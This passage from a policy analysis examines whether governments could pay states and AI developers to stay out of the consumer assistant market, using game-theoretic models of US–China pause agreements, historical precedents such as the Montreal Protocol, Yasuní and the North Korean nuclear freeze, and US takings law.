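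Neither country needs to see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager find that a sharing deal can survive in some cases where the laggard could do secret research, because the cost of that research and the risk that an accident would reveal it outweigh the laggard's chance of winning. Where the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to hand one over at fixed intervals. But after a long run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

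### When both countries pause

Gan's two countries both stop advancing their AI and pay to monitor each other. The earlier figures for their gains from a pause, a race and an unanswered advance are based on these assumptions. Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and they share control equally if both pause or both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

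| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| This country advances and the rival never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Only the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. It will restart, so the rival should believe its threat to do so. In general, the threat is credible if the control a country expects to regain is worth more than the extra cost and risk of racing. In this example, the control is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and risk total 0.8.

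A threat to race is not credible if the race would be too dangerous. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race between the two countries carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that level, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers this risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With the usual monitoring costs, an agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe reduces the payment a country would need to hold back, but it can also make the country less willing to punish cheating.

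The threat works only if inspectors find a secret programme soon enough. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors find a secret programme, in findings per month, and *w* the number of months in which a finding still comes in time. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Compliance is worth at least as much as cheating if

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383/*w*

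Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so *m* can't exceed 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. During the pause, the follower's capabilities stay frozen, but its computing power doubles every six months. After a year of the pause it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. This shorter catch-up time brings the agreement to its limit at month 18.9, although neither country has visibly gained on the other. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China, which Gan uses as a test, includes a five-year pause.

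Countries with more similar computing power have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could never start at the usual monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need only 3.4 months, so an agreement could start.

These dates depend heavily on invented payoffs. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the calibrated example, if a follower cheated from the start and overtook the paused leader, the leader would still reach the final milestone first, because it restarts on schedule and moves faster.

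### What a side payment would change

Gan's game has no side payments, but one is easy to add. If the leader pays the follower 0.2, the effect depends on when it pays and on what condition.

| Payment of 0.2 to the follower | Catch-up time needed, months | Agreement can hold until about month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 19 |
| At the start, with no conditions | 8.0 | 15 |
| At the end, unless inspectors caught it cheating in time | 7.2 | 18 |
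| At the end, only if it really complied | 5.4 | 26 |
| At the end, only if it really complied, paid by a third country | 4.6 | 30 |

An unconditional payment at the start makes the agreement end sooner. The follower keeps the money whether or not it cheats, so it is as tempted as before, while the leader has only 1.3 left to gain and will pay for less monitoring. A payment that depends on actual compliance raises the follower's payoff from cooperating to 2.7 and leaves its payoff from successful cheating at 3.2, so weaker monitoring is enough to deter cheating. The third and fourth rows differ in whether a follower that cheats undetected still receives the payment. A secret advance would presumably become obvious once the follower used it, so the payer should wait until then to pay.

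If the leader offers more than about 0.24, it has so little left to gain from the agreement that the leader itself becomes too tempted to cheat. Payments from a third country avoid this problem, which is a good argument for having other governments contribute.

In real life, even 0.2 would be an enormous payment, equal to a fifth of the value each country is assumed to place on its own survival, leaving strategic control aside. Gan has no evidence for these values, but if strategic stakes are anywhere near this large, ordinary sums of money would barely affect a government's decision. A share of control might affect it more. In one of Gan's variations, the follower expects 55% of strategic control instead of half, both in a race and under the agreement. This extends the agreement to month 25.7, about as far as the leader's best payment does.

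A cheaper option is for the leader to replace part of the payment with help on safety research, such as sharing its methods. If the follower matches the leader's safety work during the pause, cooperation becomes less dangerous and more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. In Gan's model, sharing safety methods doesn't help the follower cheat, although some real safety methods also make AI models more useful.

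### Revocable access and unreliable givers

Sharing AI can spread the capability an agreement is supposed to restrain. A country that receives chips or a copy of a powerful model could leave the agreement and use them to build assistants. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits to be "robust to their defection", so that a state that leaves can't keep assets that help it compete. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing narrow models instead of general ones, or models one to three generations old. The giver could also run the model on its own computers, slow it down, monitor its use and cut off access after a breach.

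But Stafford and Trager's deal works because the recipient becomes strong enough to race again if the leader cheats. Remote access doesn't give the recipient that strength, because it learns little about how the technology works and loses the benefits if the leader switches off access. These limits make the offer safer for the leader but harder for the recipient to rely on. As the leader pulls ahead, the deal could collapse in the same way as one based on cash payments.

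*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a possible compromise. The leading country could put a model on secure devices in the other country, where the recipient could use it privately and the leading country could not take it back. The devices would still enforce agreed limits on use. However, the leading country could refuse to share the next model. The hardware also needs further development, and MIRI's draft cites an estimate that chip controls strong enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

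Dividing a year's payment and a year's restraint into quarters reduces how much either side can lose, because neither can be cheated of much more than a quarter's worth before it notices. China could begin by halting a programme without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States failed to pay. Keeping the programme intact would also preserve some of the threat that makes the United States' promise believable.

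Escrow protects a firm from a payer that changes its mind, but it is harder to arrange between great powers, which would need a custodian that both trust and neither can pressure. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and China would surely consider that before agreeing to an account in Europe. *Sharing the AI Windfall* concedes that the usual devices may all fail if one country gains such an advantage that it can break any promise without consequences. A country that expects another to gain that advantage would want to be paid beforehand, but early payment does the least to keep it in the agreement.

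Some states may refuse because they don't want to depend on a foreign supplier. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. A mutual veto would make the states depend on each other. In the hardware proposal, each group of states could disable much of the others' AI computing, which would give the states that are behind some bargaining power. That protection could become too weak if the leading states pulled far enough ahead in technology and economic strength.

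American voters might also resent sending money to a competitor while their own assistants disappeared. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate directly with China's government without special clearance, so payments to Chinese AI companies would be hard to get through Congress. Shared scientific tools or a trade concession might be easier to defend. The prospect of payment could also encourage a country to speed up its AI programme first, to have more to sell. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard far behind the leader has a similar incentive, because the leader offers it nothing until it gets closer.

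### The United States and China

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the United States about seven months ahead of China and suggests that the incentives to sign an agreement may be sensitive to the size of this gap. That lead is close to the six months in Gan's example. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries, so we can't tell from a figure in months whether it is the right size for a deal on their terms.

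A seven-month lag also matters less for selling assistants than for winning a race to a breakthrough. If American companies left the market, many of their customers abroad would accept a slightly older Chinese model, particularly if it were cheaper. By staying out too, China would give up those sales, and it could expect something in return.

It isn't obvious, however, that the United States should pay China. Chinese developers almost certainly earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic from comparable products, so if both countries left the human-facing market, American companies would lose more current income. Washington would have to compensate them or force them out, while also offering something to Beijing. China might argue that it was giving up future growth, but the United States could argue the same.

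Chips would be the most direct form of payment, but they would also help China train the models that worry Washington. The United States has already treated chip access as something to ration and trade. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a late Biden administration rule that sorted the world into three groups with different access to advanced chips. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, days before it was due to take effect. The administration had shown interest in using access as leverage in deals with individual countries. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join *Chips for Peace* and notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry. If it succeeds, both the offer of American chips and the threat to withhold them will lose much of their value.

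Scientific AI might be a better offer. The United States and China could share models for drug discovery or materials, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers civilian technology to states that give up weapons. But China can build many such tools itself, so the United States would have to offer noticeably better ones. Chinese developers have also released many capable general models for anyone to download. Beijing could stop new releases, but it couldn't recall the old ones, and outsiders could build assistants on them.

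Payment would be unnecessary if each country thought restraint was in its own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each country's interest. The argument is harder to apply to assistants. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the negotiating countries fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but few governments are that afraid of the assistants their citizens use every day.

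### Smaller states that could host outsiders

A company that wants to stay in the assistant market could move to a country outside the agreement. Paying that country to turn the company away is cheaper than paying the company to stay out. In the three-firm example, a lone seller earns 50 a year. A government that taxed it at 20% would collect 10, so it might turn the company away for a little more than 10, plus compensation for the lost jobs.

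Many countries could make the same offer. If 15 states could each host the company, the payer would have to pay each of them 10, or 150 in total, to prevent a single move. Paying each of the three firms what a lone seller earns would cost the same. Chip restrictions don't become more expensive with each additional host, which is one reason O'Keefe and MIRI both combine rewards for members with export controls.

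A reward could also make it less attractive for a country to build its own AI industry. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States support useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own advanced computing. Its aim is American leadership more than safety, but cheap medical and agricultural tools could serve both purposes. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* recommends shared data and models, modeled on India's public digital payment system. A country that controlled part of such a system might object less to giving up AI assistants than one that rented all its AI from companies in California.

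*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes another source of benefits, a US-led allied project that would get the best chips first and could later pass them on to licensed organisations in participating countries. Under a restraint agreement, the licence would have to limit the chips to technical work, because older chips can still run an assistant well.

Small states would also have more than one possible patron. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. If only one of the two countries supported restraint, the other could offer chips and models without that condition. If both supported it, a small state would have few alternatives and might accept very little in return for joining, though membership would then look more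 like coercion than a fair exchange.

The Gulf states would be among the hardest to deal with, because they have money, energy and large data centres. CNAS recommends that the United States continue to build secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to prevent the two countries from overtaking it in computing. Those safeguards limit only the amount of computing power. To keep outsiders out of the human-facing AI market, the contracts would also have to specify what the computers may be used for and allow someone to check.

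## Past payments to states for restraint

Governments have never paid other countries for restraint in AI, but they have paid them to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, to burn a waste gas instead of releasing it, to leave oil in the ground and to freeze a nuclear programme. Only the first of these efforts was a lasting success, and it relied on more than payments.

### Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

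Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols, foam and electronics because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. But CFCs break down the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production and use. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by the end of 1995 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

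Few developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol at first. India and China, which had almost 40% of the world's people, would not join without financial help. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. The first three-year budget was $160 million, plus $80 million to cover India and China, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). By 2025 donors had pledged $5.1 billion and the Fund had paid out $3.9 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

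The bill was low because most recipients didn't have to leave a market. A factory that switched to another coolant could keep selling refrigerators, and the Fund helped pay for the new equipment. The Fund came closest to buying out sellers in 1999, when it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants. It paid in yearly instalments that depended on inspections.

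Substitutes also arrived faster and cost less than industry had predicted. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs by redesigning how it made electronics. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) adds that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements. The treaty therefore gave them a new market to replace the one for CFCs.

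Members also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and banned imports of many products containing CFCs from those countries. The ban probably mattered a great deal to South Korea, which joined in 1992. South Korea could soon have made all the CFCs it needed, and it expected switching away from them to cost much more than the Fund would pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European customers. Barrett argues that countries believed the threat because members had their own reason to enforce the ban, which also stopped production from moving outside the treaty.

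The OECD study says the effects of money and trade restrictions cannot be separated, but suggests they worked in sequence. The Fund first brought in India and China. The market outside the treaty was then so small that almost every other country did better by joining. Some countries needed neither money nor trade restrictions to act. Sandler and Murdoch found in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s, before the Fund existed, were consistent with each acting in its own interest.

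Checking compliance depends largely on countries' own reports, and by August 1997 only 113 of 161 had sent in their figures for 1995. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) says the episode exposed a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. Even so, according to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

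Donors have become less generous as the Fund has moved on to other chemicals that warm the climate. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier budgets. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Secretariat calls the smaller sum adequate, but a developer that had closed its assistant business would worry about the gap.

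### Credits for burning a waste gas

Factories that make a refrigerant called HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an unwanted gas that warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could burn this gas, earn carbon credits and sell them to rich countries. They gave up almost nothing, since they had been throwing the gas away. Their income from the credits depended on how much gas they burned and the price of credits, and nobody promised them a fixed sum.

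Plants could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per credit, while credits peaked at more than €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Suppose a plant produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 with every 100 tonnes of refrigerant. The scheme counted each tonne as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the plant would earn 35,100 credits. At €10 each, they would bring in €351,000, and burning the gas would cost at most €35,100. Barrett cites an estimate by the researcher Michael Wara that some plants could earn nearly twice as much from credits as from the refrigerant. Wara also estimated that paying only for the destruction would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion.

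A plant could earn more by making unneeded refrigerant or by running its process to produce more waste gas. The rules for developing countries limited how much gas each plant could claim credits for, but *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants still produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for it. The clearest abuse came under a related scheme in Russia. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied plants there that burned HFC-23 and another greenhouse gas. Carbon Pulse reported that three large projects removed safeguards from their paperwork in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. The Russian government had little reason to stop them, because the country's emissions were so far below its Kyoto limit that it could hand out credits at no cost to itself.

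Inspectors could measure how much gas a plant burned, but not how much it would have produced without the payments. A later study covered by Carbon Pulse found that some plants in developing countries had raised production while officials were setting their limits, and that other plants had received too few credits as a result. The two errors may have cancelled out, so the overall damage is uncertain. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

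Paying only the cost of restraint, as the Multilateral Fund does, would have avoided most of this. But the same rule would save little in the assistant market, where the main cost of restraint is forgone profit. A payer would also have to avoid paying for each act of restraint, such as each new model a state agreed not to release, because the state could then announce more models to collect more payments.

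### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, a part of the Amazon that is home to groups who avoid contact with outsiders. UNDP (2013) valued the oil at $7.2 billion at 2007 prices. In return, Correa asked other countries for $3.6 billion, half the revenue Ecuador would lose, or a little over $4 a barrel.

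A trust fund run by the United Nations Development Programme held the donations. Each donor that gave more than $50,000 received a certificate promising its money back if Ecuador drilled, according to *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (Ecuador Times, 2013). Drilling would have been easy to detect, because nobody can secretly drill hundreds of wells and build a pipeline.

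By August 2013 donors had paid in about $13.3 million, less than 2 cents a barrel. Amazon Watch, a campaign group, counted another $116 million in pledges, though other counts are higher. Correa then abandoned the plan, explaining that "the world has failed us", as quoted in DW's *Ecuador drops drilling objection*.

Each donor could hope that others would pay, since the climate benefits would reach everyone. Donors also had some reason to doubt a promise that would have to outlast many governments. The certificates entitled them to a refund if Ecuador drilled, but did not remove its incentive to drill. If Ecuador had collected the full $3.6 billion and then drilled, it would have had to return that money but would have earned $7.2 billion from the oil at 2007 prices, leaving it $3.6 billion better off than if it had kept its promise. By 2013 oil cost about 50% more, so the gain from drilling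 would have been even larger. The offer therefore met the joining condition only if Ecuadorians valued the forest enough to give up the other half of the revenue, and would have continued to meet it only if they went on valuing the forest that much.

In a 2023 referendum, after drilling had begun in Yasuní, 58.95% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop it, with no foreign payment on offer. The state closed the first of 247 wells a year later, according to Morales (2024) in *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*. In August 2026 members of the Waorani people were still demanding the closure, according to La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026), and a month later the oil was still flowing, according to Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026). A government may be slow to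 close a business that earns it money, even when its own voters have told it to.

### Reactors and oil for a nuclear freeze

In October 1994, under the Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme and eventually dismantle it. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. An international body, KEDO, carried out the American side. Japan and South Korea paid for most of the reactor work, and the United States helped pay for the oil, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*.

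The oil cost about $30 million in 1995 and later more than $100 million a year. Congressional Research Service (2002) lists raising this money each year among the problems American officials faced. The two reactors were supposed to cost about $4.6 billion. KEDO spent roughly $1.5 billion on them and finished neither. The first reactor was due in 2003, but builders did not start pouring concrete until August 2002, and the reactor would not have been ready before 2008.

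International inspectors monitored the frozen plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and the freeze held for eight years. In October 2002, according to American officials, North Korea admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, which it could run in buildings the inspectors never visited. KEDO stopped its oil shipments the next month. By the end of the year, North Korea had said it would restart its plants and had expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

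It isn't clear whether North Korea cheated because the reactors were late or would have cheated anyway. Either way, the structure of the deal made it fragile. The largest payment was years away, so North Korea had little to lose by cheating once it doubted that the reactors would come. It had also kept its old plants. This protected it if the payer broke its word, but it also meant that after eight years of payments, North Korea could restart the plants within months.

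The freeze still had some value, because North Korea would probably have made much more plutonium during those years without it. A restraint agreement that kept a country out of the assistant market for eight years might also be worth paying for, particularly if researchers used the time well.

### Buying the asset instead

All four schemes left the recipient in control of whatever it had agreed not to use. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) argues that a group of countries worried about climate change should buy foreign coal, oil and gas deposits and leave them untouched. If the group just burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If it produces less, the price rises and other countries produce more. Most estimates suggest that these responses undo 5% to 25% of the group's effort.

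The group should start with the deposits that are barely worth extracting. If oil sells for 50 a barrel and a foreign deposit costs 48 a barrel to extract, the owner would earn only 2 a barrel. If each barrel does 10 worth of harm to the group, both sides gain from a sale at, say, 5 a barrel. As these barrels leave the market and the price rises, the group must also buy deposits that the higher price would make profitable. Eventually the remaining foreign producers have no deposits that a small price rise would make worth developing. The group can then cut its own production without foreign producers increasing theirs.

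Harstad also considers who would join the group of buyers. In a simple version with identical countries, only three would join if nobody could trade deposits. If the buyers had to compensate whole countries for more expensive fuel and lost production, only two would join, because being paid would be more attractive than paying. If the buyers had to compensate only the producers, every country might join under some conditions. The AI equivalent would be to pay developers but not users, which would be cheaper but impose a large loss on the public.

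Harstad acknowledges that buyers may put off buying, owners may search for new deposits just to sell them, and a government may seize a deposit after selling it. Leasing might avoid such seizures. In *Want to stop climate change?* (2012), Harstad told Mongabay that the analysis had strengthened his belief in projects like Yasuní. Yasuní failed the following year, but it was closer to a lease than a sale, since Ecuador kept the oil and could still decide to extract it.

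For AI, the equivalent asset could be chips, companies or licences. Chips are the easiest to find and count. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, and few companies can make them. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a plan in which governments would move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres and allow only those centres to receive new ones. But a payer that bought chips and left them idle would also take them from scientific AI. Chipmakers would see the extra demand and build more factories, which is a worse form of Harstad's problem of searching for new deposits. The purchase would also lose its effect over time because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes.

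Buying a company would give the payer control over its models, data and brand. The payer could close the assistant business and keep the scientific one, and would not have to worry about the firm secretly breaking its promise. The closest published proposal, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would merge private developers into the US-led allied project described earlier. This might reduce the number of leading projects from about four to one. The project is meant to develop advanced AI, not to leave a market, but a single public owner could decide to leave more easily than four competitors could.

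Harstad's method of buying the cheapest assets first would fail with AI assistant companies. Buying an oil deposit takes a fixed amount of oil off the market, but when an assistant company is bought out, its rivals can serve its customers by renting more computers. Buying the ten weakest companies would achieve very little, so the payer would have to buy the strongest ones, for at least hundreds of billions of dollars. Even then, as with a spin-off, the staff could leave and start a new company.

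If governments limited how many companies could sell assistants, the licences to sell them would be the closest match to oil deposits. A payer could then buy licences and retire them, much as some governments have bought back fishing permits to protect fish stocks. But the licences would be scarce only by law, and a government could later issue more. If a foreign government let anyone sell assistants without a licence, the payer would have nothing to buy there.

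### How the assistant market compares

The last row of the table uses the earlier estimate of the yearly payment needed to match what investors expect OpenAI and Anthropic to earn from consumer products.

| | Gain given up | Substitutes | Ease of checking | Parties | Penalties besides lost payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Small | Good, sometimes cheaper | Fairly easy | Nearly every country | Trade bans |
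| HFC-23 | Almost none | None needed | Easy to measure gas burned, hard to tell what plants would have made | About 20 plants | Few |
| Yasuní oil | $7.2 billion | None for the lost revenue | Easy | One seller, many possible donors | Refund to donors |
| North Korea's freeze | Nuclear weapons | Energy, but no other weapons | Easy at known sites, hard elsewhere | One recipient, three main payers | Threat of sanctions or force |
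| Consumer AI products | $57–100 billion a year | Poor for developers | Easy for public sales, hard for training | Few leading sellers, many possible hosts | None yet |

The assistant market looks worst on the size of the gain to be given up. Even the lower figure in the table, $57 billion a year, is more than 14 times what the Multilateral Fund has paid out in its history. Governments raised less than 1% of the $3.6 billion that Ecuador wanted. A state would lose less than its companies would, because it receives only part of their profits in tax, but it would then have to compensate them or force them to stop.

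The lack of a substitute for AI assistants is nearly as discouraging. People who gave up CFCs kept their refrigerators, but people who gave up assistants would lose the product itself. Chemical companies could sell the replacements for CFCs, while a developer that left the assistant market could earn only a little from scientific AI. Countries first replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which do at most about a ninth as much damage to the ozone layer as the main CFC, and agreed to phase those out later. An AI agreement could similarly let developers sell a less dangerous assistant for some years, perhaps one based on Scientist AI, if somebody can build one that customers want. This would greatly reduce the payment, but it would also keep knowledge of people in the AI system and so give up much of the safety that Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

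Public sales would be easy to spot, but secret training, like North Korea's uranium programme, would be hard to detect. Scientists can measure CFCs released anywhere because the gases mix into the atmosphere, but a model trained in secret leaves no such trace. An agreement that covered only large groups of chips might also miss developers that learned to use smaller groups.

A few companies in two countries dominate the market, which should make bargaining easier than it was for CFCs. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects every state that could host frontier development to sign, and assistants can run in many more places than frontier development can. Yasuní also suggests that having a single seller doesn't help if there are many potential payers and none is obliged to contribute. The Multilateral Fund reduced this problem by asking each rich country for a share based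 on the existing scale for United Nations dues.

Members of a restraint agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by refusing to sell chips to outsiders and blocking outsiders' AI assistants. Blocking these assistants would protect the members' own citizens, so outsiders could reasonably believe the threat. The block would be harder to enforce than a ban on refrigerators, though, because people can download a model or reach a foreign website without passing through customs. Members also could not ban everything an assistant had helped to produce. Governments considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped it because inspectors often had no practical way to tell which goods had been made with CFCs.

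Outsiders would need to impose these penalties on a country that broke its promise. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to it. Barrett considers the penalty worthless because the country would be punishing itself. By contrast, South Korea could not decide whether Americans would keep buying its electronics. To deter a country from hosting assistant companies in the same way, members would have to threaten trade worth more to it than those companies.

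Montreal's cuts were also permanent, which gave chemical companies reason to invest in replacements and close their old plants. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals to limit AI are for agreements that would eventually end. Companies that expected to sell assistants again would have reason to keep their staff, data and computers ready. The payer would have to offer enough to outweigh what these companies hoped to earn by returning, for as long as the agreement lasted.

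## Legal restrictions combined with compensation

A government can make it illegal for its own developers to sell assistants, an option it lacks with foreign states. The payments calculated so far had to be large because a developer could refuse the money and keep selling, but under a ban it would gain nothing by refusing.

### What compensation is for when selling is illegal

In the three-firm example, a payer needed about 68 a year to keep every firm out. Under a ban, firms have no choice about joining, so the joining condition no longer matters. A firm could still cheat, but a penalty can deter it. If a firm could earn 50 from a year of illegal sales and had a nine in ten chance of being caught, any fine above 56 would make cheating unprofitable. Some firms might go bankrupt before they paid the fine, so regulators would also want the power to prosecute managers.

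The government could then pay nothing, but it might choose to cover costs that the firms can't recover. If each of the three firms had spent 40 on data centres that were useless for anything else, a single payment of 120 would cover their losses, whereas the escrow fund in the earlier example needed 682. For real developers these costs could be very large. A ban on selling assistants wouldn't make it illegal to buy computing, so developers would probably still owe their suppliers everything they had promised to spend.

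Compensation can also reduce opposition to the ban. At a 10% discount rate, losing 20 a year forever costs each firm 200, or 600 for all three. A lobbying campaign that would make the ban ten percentage points less likely to pass is therefore worth up to 60 to them, but only 30 if the government promises to cover half their losses. A legislature might pay compensation for this political reason even where property law doesn't require it.

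### When American law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". If the government seized a developer's data centres, or took its models for public use, it would almost certainly owe their market value. If it only banned the sale of assistants, it would probably owe much less, and perhaps nothing.

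The oldest important case is *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Kansas had banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol in 1881, which reduced the value of Peter Mugler's brewery from $10,000 to at most $2,500. The Supreme Court ruled that the state owed him no compensation, because he still owned the building and the state had only stopped him from using it in a way that legislators considered harmful. National Prohibition closed most of the American alcohol trade in 1920, also without compensation.

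Courts have since become more willing to treat a severe regulation as a taking. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), they usually weigh how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and what kind of action the government took. An AI developer could show an enormous loss. It would have more trouble showing that it reasonably expected to avoid such a rule, since developers have warned for years that their products are dangerous and that governments may regulate them.

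Forgone profit, which is most of the cost of buying developers out, gets especially little legal protection. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court let the government ban the sale of eagle feathers that traders already owned, and called lost profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court required compensation for rules that leave land with no economic value, but said that people who own goods for sale should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless.

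A government that breaks a promise can owe compensation even where property law doesn't require it. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress withdrew the treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. A developer that closed its assistant business in return for ten yearly payments would therefore be safer with a signed contract than with payments that depended on each year's budget.

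Compensation can't make a ban lawful if it violates freedom of speech, however, and this may be a bigger obstacle than property law. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against the AI companion company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a ban on all assistants would restrict far more speech than a lawsuit over one product.

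### What foreign investors could claim

Many investment treaties let foreign companies seek compensation from a host government before a panel of arbitrators. Arbitrators have often awarded nothing when a rule protects the public and treats foreign and domestic firms alike. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed about $970 million after California banned a petrol additive that contained its product, and lost in 2005. In 2016, Philip Morris lost a similar case over Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules.

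Governments do worse in compensation disputes if they encouraged the investment. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear power stations in 2010, then reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident a few months later. Vattenfall, a Swedish company, took Germany to arbitration, and Germany's constitutional court separately ruled that power companies were entitled to some compensation. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

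American officials have also been encouraging investment. President Trump promised on 29 September that the government wouldn't limit AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A speech probably isn't a binding commitment to an investor, but a signed agreement over a data centre might be.

### Tobacco quotas, fishing boats and farmland

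From the 1930s, American farmers needed a quota to sell the main kinds of tobacco at a supported price. Congress abolished the quotas in 2004 and compensated quota owners at $7 a pound and growers at $3 a pound, spread over ten years. The compensation programme cost about $9.6 billion, which the government raised through a levy on tobacco manufacturers and importers.

The tobacco buyout payments made it politically possible to end a privilege that many farming families depended on, but farmers could still grow tobacco. The number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007. The harvest fell by about a quarter in the first year, then recovered much of that loss as production moved to fewer, larger farms. A levy on AI companies could fund a buyout, as a levy on tobacco companies did, though it would raise little if they sold only technical AI.

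Governments have used buybacks to pay people to stop fishing. In the 1990s the United States spent about $24 million to retire 79 boats that caught cod and similar fish off New England. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that 62 boats with previously unused permits had since begun to fish. A later scheme on the Pacific coast bought out 91 boats and their permits for about $46 million. The fishermen who stayed agreed to repay roughly $36 million of that through a fee on their catch, because they expected to catch more with fewer competitors. A buyout of every AI developer in the assistant market could not be repaid this way, because no developers would remain to pay the fee.

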